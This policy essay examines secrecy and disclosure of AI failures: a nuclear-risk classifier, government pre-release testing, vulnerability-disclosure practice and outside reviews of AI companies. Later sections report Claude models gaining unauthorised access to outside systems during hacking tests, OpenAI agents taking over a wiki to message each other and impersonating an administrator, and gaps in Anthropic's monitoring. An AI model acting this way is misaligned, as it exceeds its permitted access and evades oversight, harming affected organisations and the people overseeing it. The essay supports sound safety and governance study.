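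Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing. It did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had used to make those adjustments. If it reused prompts, the classifier might do worse on unfamiliar conversations than in the final tests.

### The classifier in real use

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that they were harmless.

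The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red teamers entered during routine work, without knowing the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a test in which everyone knows what the classifier is meant to detect. However, Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red teamers tried, and it published no error rates for real use.

Missed conversations are much harder to count than false alarms. Staff can review a flagged conversation and find it harmless, but a missed one looks like any other. Anthropic could review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but worrying ones are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Its reviewers might also fail to recognise a dangerous detail because they lack the classified knowledge for which the company needed the NNSA's help.

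### Can outsiders check its coverage?

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the journalist Gault (2025) asked whether the safeguard would work. One critic is Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is unnecessary.

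One reply is that a model might work out something sensitive from public information. American law allows for this, since even a private citizen can create Restricted Data. Anthropic also justifies the work partly by its models' growing ability, so a safeguard that one model doesn't need may be useful for a later one. How much a model can infer is an empirical question, though, and the people best able to answer it publish few details.

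Another reply is that the classifier is meant to detect worrying conversations, so it could help Anthropic notice a person who is seriously trying to develop a weapon even if Claude gives that person nothing useful. Khlaaf's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the classifier keeps secrets safe than against its use as a warning system.

Neither reply tells outsiders how much the classifier covers. They have the overall scores, but not the NNSA's list or the test prompts. If the list left out a dangerous subject, the test would probably leave it out too, and the detection rate would look just as good. Suppose, for illustration, that the list covered 80% of dangerous subjects and that the classifier caught nothing outside them. Its true detection rate would be

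0.80 × 0.948 ≈ 0.76.

The NNSA had reason to leave some subjects off the list or describe them vaguely, because a detailed entry might itself reveal a secret. It also had good reason not to publish the list, because people could use it to reword their questions and avoid detection.

Anthropic can answer that government experts checked the labels. These experts had the necessary knowledge, but they had also helped to build the classifier. Scientists with clearances who answered to neither organisation could write new test prompts from classified knowledge and publish only the classifier's score. Outsiders would still have to trust these scientists, but would no longer depend entirely on the classifier's creators.

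### The government's wider testing programme

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, is the main government contact for companies that want their AI models tested. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Department of Commerce puts the Department of Energy in charge of nuclear-related tests of these models, both classified and unclassified. Because of compartmentalization, the Commerce staff who negotiate access to the models can learn the classified results only if they have clearances and a need to know.

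The agencies work together through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The task force began with experts from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and assess risks in nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military technology.

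In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can give feedback through TRAINS. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. These tests are relevant to Khlaaf's objection because they could show whether a model has any dangerous nuclear knowledge for a classifier to protect.

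The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements also left out some frontier developers.

### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order adding a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not set the threshold or mention nuclear knowledge.

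Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

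The Congressional Research Service thought early testing might catch dangerous abilities sooner, but could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, the definition was too narrow or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. That risk is a good reason to keep the models and some test results secret.

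Critics doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the threat of export controls leaves developers little choice. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If developers feel threatened, they may be less candid with government testers.

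### The administration's refusal to publish the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The group supports rigorous testing, but objects that officials are deciding which companies can release models, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

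The government soon sent the group 132 pages, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter.

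| Withheld records | Pages | Reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

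The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. According to the government, the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, and a spy seeking an unreleased model would benefit from knowing who already had one. The benchmark's questions also need protection, because a developer could train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

It is harder to judge from outside whether the framework itself needs to be secret. It may contain thresholds or test details that would help an adversary, but it presumably also covers ordinary procedure, such as what a developer must hand over and who decides. The government says it could not separate any part for release. It also claims a need to protect confidential advice, which is unrelated to keeping information from enemies. As with the 1951 dispute over the size of the nuclear arsenal, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of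 the refusal comes from a real fear of leaks.

### What developers and other researchers learn

Developers who take part in government tests can learn a lot. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's safeguards, which it then fixed. The nuclear work also gave the company a list it could not have written alone.

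Developers may learn less from the classified hacking benchmark. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", the same loose wording that section 1501 uses for lessons from Pentagon failures. A developer told only that its model is covered will not know which ability caused concern. More detailed feedback would help it design a specific safeguard, but might reveal enough about the test to make the next result unreliable. Testers could reduce this problem by describing the type of weakness and keeping the exact questions secret.

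Other companies depend on what the first developer and the government choose to pass on. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The approach would help least with models that anyone can download, because a user who runs a model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

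Independent researchers can copy the general method in another sensitive field by asking experts for a list of warning signs, generating artificial conversations and having the experts check the labels. But they cannot repeat the nuclear test or find out which kinds of prompts the classifier missed.

The secrecy around the framework also keeps more basic information from researchers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Whether companies can share models abroad matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models. A researcher who finds a dangerous hacking ability in a released model also cannot know whether the government's testers missed it or found it and considered it acceptable.

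## Deciding which AI failures to share

An official who receives reports of AI failures, such as the one who would be appointed under section 1501, has to decide which parts other people may see. In past cases, organisations withheld different information from different people. The causes ranged from a wish to protect weapon designs to a simple mistake.

| Case | Information withheld | From whom | Main reason | What got the lesson through |
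|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime Oak Ridge | How water makes uranium more dangerous | Plant staff | The Army kept bomb physics at Los Alamos | Visits by Segrè and Feynman |
| Nuclear weapon incidents, 1957–1967 | Many incident reports | Some of Sandia's safety engineers | The military thought them too minor to pass on | A freedom-of-information request, decades later |
| Soviet criticality accidents | The accidents themselves | Foreign specialists | Cold War secrecy | A joint Russian and American record in 2000 |
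| Coded locks, 1962 | Engineering details | The Soviet Union | Protecting weapon designs | A public talk, with uncertain effect |
| Thresher records, 1963–2020 | Most of the inquiry's evidence | The public | Hiding what submarines can do | SUBSAFE inside the Navy, a lawsuit outside it |
| W69 warhead, to 1990 | The danger in a fire | The public, and partly Congress | Weapon secrecy and rivalry between departments | Testimony to Congress and a newspaper report |
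| RBMK reactors, 1975–1986 | A clear account of the design flaws | Reactor operators | Probably the weapons ministry's reputation | The Chernobyl disaster |
| Patriot clock error, 1991 | Nothing known, but the warning was vague | Patriot crews | A mistaken belief about running times | Corrected software, one day late |
| Claude Gov, since 2025 | Prompts and answers | Anthropic | Protecting military operations | Feedback from Pentagon users |
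| Nuclear classifier, 2024–2025 | Classified tests | Anthropic | Protecting weapon secrets | A list of warning signs that officials could share |
| White House testing framework, 2026 | The rules and the companies taking part | The public and researchers | National security and confidential advice | Little so far, despite a lawsuit |

At Oak Ridge and in the RBMK stations, secrecy kept information from people who could have prevented an accident, and telling them privately could have been enough. Private briefings were not enough in the W69 dispute because secrecy kept information from people who could have pressed officials to act. An official therefore needs to work out who could act on a lesson before deciding how widely to share it.

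The table may make secrecy look worse than it was. If an enemy never finds a flaw because nobody published it, historians have no accident to study. They also can't count failures that are still secret, which biases the record in favor of secrecy.

### The case for keeping a flaw secret

If a drone's vision model failed to recognise trucks under a particular pattern of netting, a report of the failure would help engineers fix it, but an enemy could also learn from it which netting to buy. The enemy could cover its trucks within days, while the drone's developer might need months to train, test and get approval for a new model. Publishing the flaw during those months could lead to deaths.

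Some failures also reveal a mission. If a model mistranslates a dialect spoken in only one valley, a report of the error shows where the military is listening. Other failures expose a capability, such as how sharp a military's satellite pictures are. A report that a model misreads ship numbers in pictures below a certain sharpness would help an enemy work this out. Removing the unit's name would not help in either case, because the lesson itself reveals the secret.

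Individually harmless reports can become sensitive when someone combines them. One complaint about a model's Korean grammar reveals almost nothing, but a sudden rise in such complaints might reveal preparations for an operation. This is a reason to publish yearly totals in broad categories instead of every report as it arrives.

Publishing a fix can also help a rival's armed forces, because models they trained on similar data might have the same flaw as an American model. The United States would want the rival to fix a flaw that might start a war by accident, but not one that only made the rival's missiles less accurate.

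### Swire's model

These arguments for secrecy are strongest when the enemy can't easily find the flaw on its own. Peter Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* examines when that is likely. Swire, a law professor, had worked on encryption and computer security in the Clinton White House.

Swire's main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may stop the first intruder, but anyone who survives the fall or watches it can warn others, so later intruders walk around the pit. Hiding a defence therefore works best against a first attack and less well when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. The defender can regain some advantage by digging several pits or moving them unpredictably.

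A filter gives the user some information each time it refuses a request. A monitor that silently flags conversations for review does not, just as an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Developers therefore have a better reason to hide how a silent monitor works than how a filter refuses requests.

Openness also helps defenders. Outside experts may know more about a system's weaknesses than its owner does, and people who connect their own systems to it need to know whether they can trust it. Swire argues that government agencies tend to hide more than is best for society, partly because they face no competition. He also concludes that security clearances are generally a poor way to manage information about civilian computer security.

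In a 2004 version of the model, Swire compared how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The owner should publish the information if it would help only defenders and keep it secret if it would help only attackers. The hardest decisions involve information that would help both a great deal, which Swire's model suggests sharing with a limited group.

For AI, much depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get around a public chatbot's safeguards has a 1% chance of success. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

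1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Hiding a model's weakness achieves little against someone who can make 500 attempts to fool the model in an afternoon. An enemy trying to fool a drone in battle may get only a few attempts, so secrecy protects the drone much better. But if the military's model is closely related to a public one, the enemy can practise on that one first. Secrecy therefore protects the commercial models on the Pentagon's networks less than it protects a model the military trained itself on secret data.

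Swire's model covers deliberate attacks, but many AI failures involve no attacker. If an analyst's model invents an intelligence report, an enemy gains little from learning about the error unless they can plant documents that trigger it. Such failures are usually safer to disclose than weaknesses that someone could exploit.

### How the US government decides on software flaws

American intelligence agencies collect unknown software flaws so that they can break into foreign computers. The same software often runs American banks and hospitals, which stay exposed for as long as the agencies keep a flaw secret. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, setting out these steps:

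1. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement in further talks, a board of officials from across the government decides, by vote if necessary.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven working days where possible.
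5. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker can repair it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and against the effects on companies and allies. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or warning allied governments in secret.

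The National Security Agency had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, in the WannaCry attack, attackers used the stolen tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Secrecy had left users exposed for years, but the computers disabled in May belonged to owners who had not installed the fix.

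How long a flaw is worth keeping depends partly on how soon somebody else will find it. Suppose the chance that an enemy finds a flaw in a popular public model is 5% a month. Over a year, the chance would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

For a flaw in a little-known military model, with a monthly chance of 0.5%, the chance over a year would be only about 6%. These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure, but officials have to make an estimate like this.

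Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret. Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can also exclude a flaw from the process.

AI flaws fit the process only partly. A software maker can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to train a new model, and the flaw may remain even then. The charter deals with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so it would probably not cover a model that invents sources without outside interference. AI developers also have no seat on the board, although the Department of Commerce can speak for business.

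### Rules for four kinds of information

A report on one AI failure may contain a general pattern of failure, a way to test for it, an exploitable flaw and details of a military operation. The Pentagon could separate these parts and release each under its own rules, such as those below.

| Kind of information | Who could receive it | In what form | After what delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failure patterns | Everyone | A short description with no prompts, units or places | Days or weeks |
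| Test methods | Developers and outside researchers; only trusted testers see the current questions | Instructions and software, with sample questions | Methods at once, questions after testers replace them |
| Exploitable flaws | The developer and military users first, then civilian users and the public | A working example with invented data, and precautions for users | Days for the developer; for the public, after a repair or about 90 days |
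| Operational details | Investigators with clearances and the defence committees in Congress | The full record on a classified network, and later a public summary | At once for investigators, about a year for the summary |

**General failure patterns** help defenders most and attackers least. For example, a developer could disclose that its model invents a report number when the real numbers have a gap. Other developers could then look for the same error without learning anything about the port the analyst was studying. Anthropic shared a similar lesson publicly in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company had failed to run its filters against biological weapons on some conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Other companies could check whether their own filters covered contractors, without learning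 how to get around such filters.

A few general patterns help attackers, especially when nobody has described them before. The official would need a specialist to check each description, but should usually publish it.

Sharing **test methods** helps everyone who wants to measure the same problem. The exact questions lose their value once developers know them, so testers can publish the method and replace the questions regularly. They should still hold back techniques that a rival could use to raise a model's performance.

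Investigators often leave out details that outsiders could use to repeat a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described its methods when it published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. Cotra (2026), who worked on the investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra nevertheless thinks that a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can.

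Disclosing **exploitable flaws** helps both sides the most, so the order in which people hear about them matters. The developer should usually hear within days, because nobody else can retrain the model. Users need a precaution at the same time, such as a ban on opening documents from unknown senders. Security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days before publishing a flaw. That seems a reasonable default for AI too, with a possible extension if no repair exists.

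American officials may want to keep a flaw secret so that they can use it against an enemy's copy of the model. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process already deals with that choice for software. For AI, a yearly review would be too slow, so the board could reconsider a secret flaw whenever the developer releases a new version. A flaw absent from the new version is less useful for spying and less dangerous to disclose, though many users may still run the old one.

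**Operational details** mostly help an enemy. An engineer rarely needs to know the target of a strike to repair a model, and can usually work with an invented example. But when people die, their families and the public have a separate reason to know what happened. Britain published a summary of the Tornado shootdown after 14 months, and the Drell panel published its reasoning while keeping its section on individual weapons secret. Either approach could work for a fatal AI failure.

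None of these rules would work if the official had to ask permission for every sentence. Staff who write the original report could put the four kinds of information in separate fields, so that a reviewer can release the general pattern without reading an operation's logs. The default release dates would also require anyone who wants a delay to explain it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of the older evidence comes from nuclear history, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect these rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, changes quickly and depends heavily on private developers. Hatz replies that history can still be useful despite these differences, because finding out why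 a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

#### Private developers

The American government owned its nuclear weapons and paid for the laboratories that designed them. It could order an engineer with a clearance to study any fault. Frontier AI companies own their models' designs, and most of their engineers have no clearances. A company can also lose customers or be sued after admitting a fault. The Pentagon therefore needs contract terms that specify in advance which failures the developer will be told about and which it must disclose.

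The government also can't keep a dangerous idea secret by controlling a few laboratories. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos. If Ord is right, rivals will soon have similar models with similar faults, and hiding the faults will give less protection than it appears to.

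#### Copies that cost nothing

Engineers had to open or replace each unsafe warhead individually, which was one reason the Air Force resisted repairs. A developer that has trained a better AI model can copy it to every network at almost no cost. The remaining delay comes from testing, approval and moving users to the new version.

Copying also helps attackers. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights are public, can study it in private for as long as they like. Nobody can recall those copies after finding a flaw. Some users of a downloadable model will never install a repair, so publishing the flaw on a fixed date makes more sense than waiting until everyone has.

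#### Rapid updates

American officials often classify documents for 10 or 25 years, but a language model may be obsolete within one. Withholding a report of its failures for 10 years would protect a model that nobody uses and deprive engineers of the lesson while it was still useful. However, developers often build a new model with much of the same data and methods, so an old flaw can return. The delay should depend on whether tests show that current models still have the flaw.

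Rapid updates also weaken the evidence that any single repair worked. A submarine built under SUBSAFE stays much the same for decades, so its inspection records remain relevant. A new version of a model may introduce unintended changes in behavior, so testers have to check again that the old fault is gone.

#### One model, many users

A fault in a general-purpose model can affect all its users, whereas a fault in a warhead mainly endangered people nearby. The case for sharing is therefore stronger for the model, because more people need a warning. With more users, someone is also more likely to find the fault independently, so it is less likely to stay secret.

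Companies that use the same supplier can be affected by the same fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Any other developer using this partner's tests would have had good reason to want an early warning.

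Parts of the experience with nuclear weapons still apply because they concern people more than weapons. Officials at an AI company can be as reluctant as officials at an air base to admit a mistake, delay a launch or pass on a report that might embarrass a colleague.

### Commercial secrecy

AI companies also keep failures secret from the public and from one another. A company that explains exactly how it trains and monitors its models may help a competitor catch up. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (September 2026), the journalist Glyn Moody described how OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. Some imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before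 the public did.

Cotra argues that publication is the main way AI companies learn from each other, because social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Company researchers read each other's public documents for practical help with training and monitoring, but often find too little detail to copy a method. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, help set standards. Cotra accepts that some commercial secrets must stay out of public reports.

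An outside reviewer can sometimes read what a company won't publish. Preparing for a review may also uncover failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases of unauthorised access. It found a fourth only in August, after gathering records to share with METR and noticing a set that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and found no other case as serious.

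#### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from the company's models as of mid-July. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against human intentions, to be low. In October, after reading the internal version of the report, METR gave its view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

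Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they didn't change their conclusion about the overall risk. Anyone can learn from the review that the monitoring has problems, but engineers at other companies can't use the examples to look for the same problems in their own monitors.

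Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold such examples, because someone trying to misuse a model could exploit a known gap in its monitoring. Future models may also train on public text, so a detailed description of the gap could teach a model how to avoid being caught. Anthropic could still share the examples privately with other developers, or publish them once it had closed the gap.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their review, and the company had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A reviewer who knows the company can block publication may still write more cautiously.

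Anthropic has since given METR more access. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese newspaper that Anthropic announced the change on 15 October. Six METR staff could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and the company could not veto their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

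This reason combines commercial and safety interests. Anthropic would lose an advantage if competitors copied its methods, and faster progress everywhere could leave less time for safety work. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without seeing the material.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. The White House hasn't allowed readers to know this much about its testing framework. Reviewers of classified AI could have a similar right to say that secret evidence changed their conclusion, even if they couldn't describe the evidence.

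METR's access to several companies may eventually be more useful than its reviews of any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer with access to all four can recognise when a fault that one company considers unique also appears at another, and might be able to warn the rest without naming the source. METR can only do this with the companies' consent.

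#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside review also depends on what employees feel free to tell the reviewers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Its investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

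The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

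The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate rule about which documents staff may share, and the researchers could have broken it while sincerely trying to help an investigation. The company may also have applied a vague rule harshly to people whose concerns were inconvenient. An independent person with access to the messages and the policy might be able to tell which happened.

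Other employees will draw conclusions without that information. Someone who has noticed a fault may now hesitate to describe it to an evaluator, or may lose weeks by asking a lawyer first. To reduce this problem, a company could agree with the evaluator, before an investigation starts, on a written list of what staff may share and a person who can quickly approve anything else. The company could still discipline someone who leaked a trade secret, and an employee accused of leaking one could point to the list.
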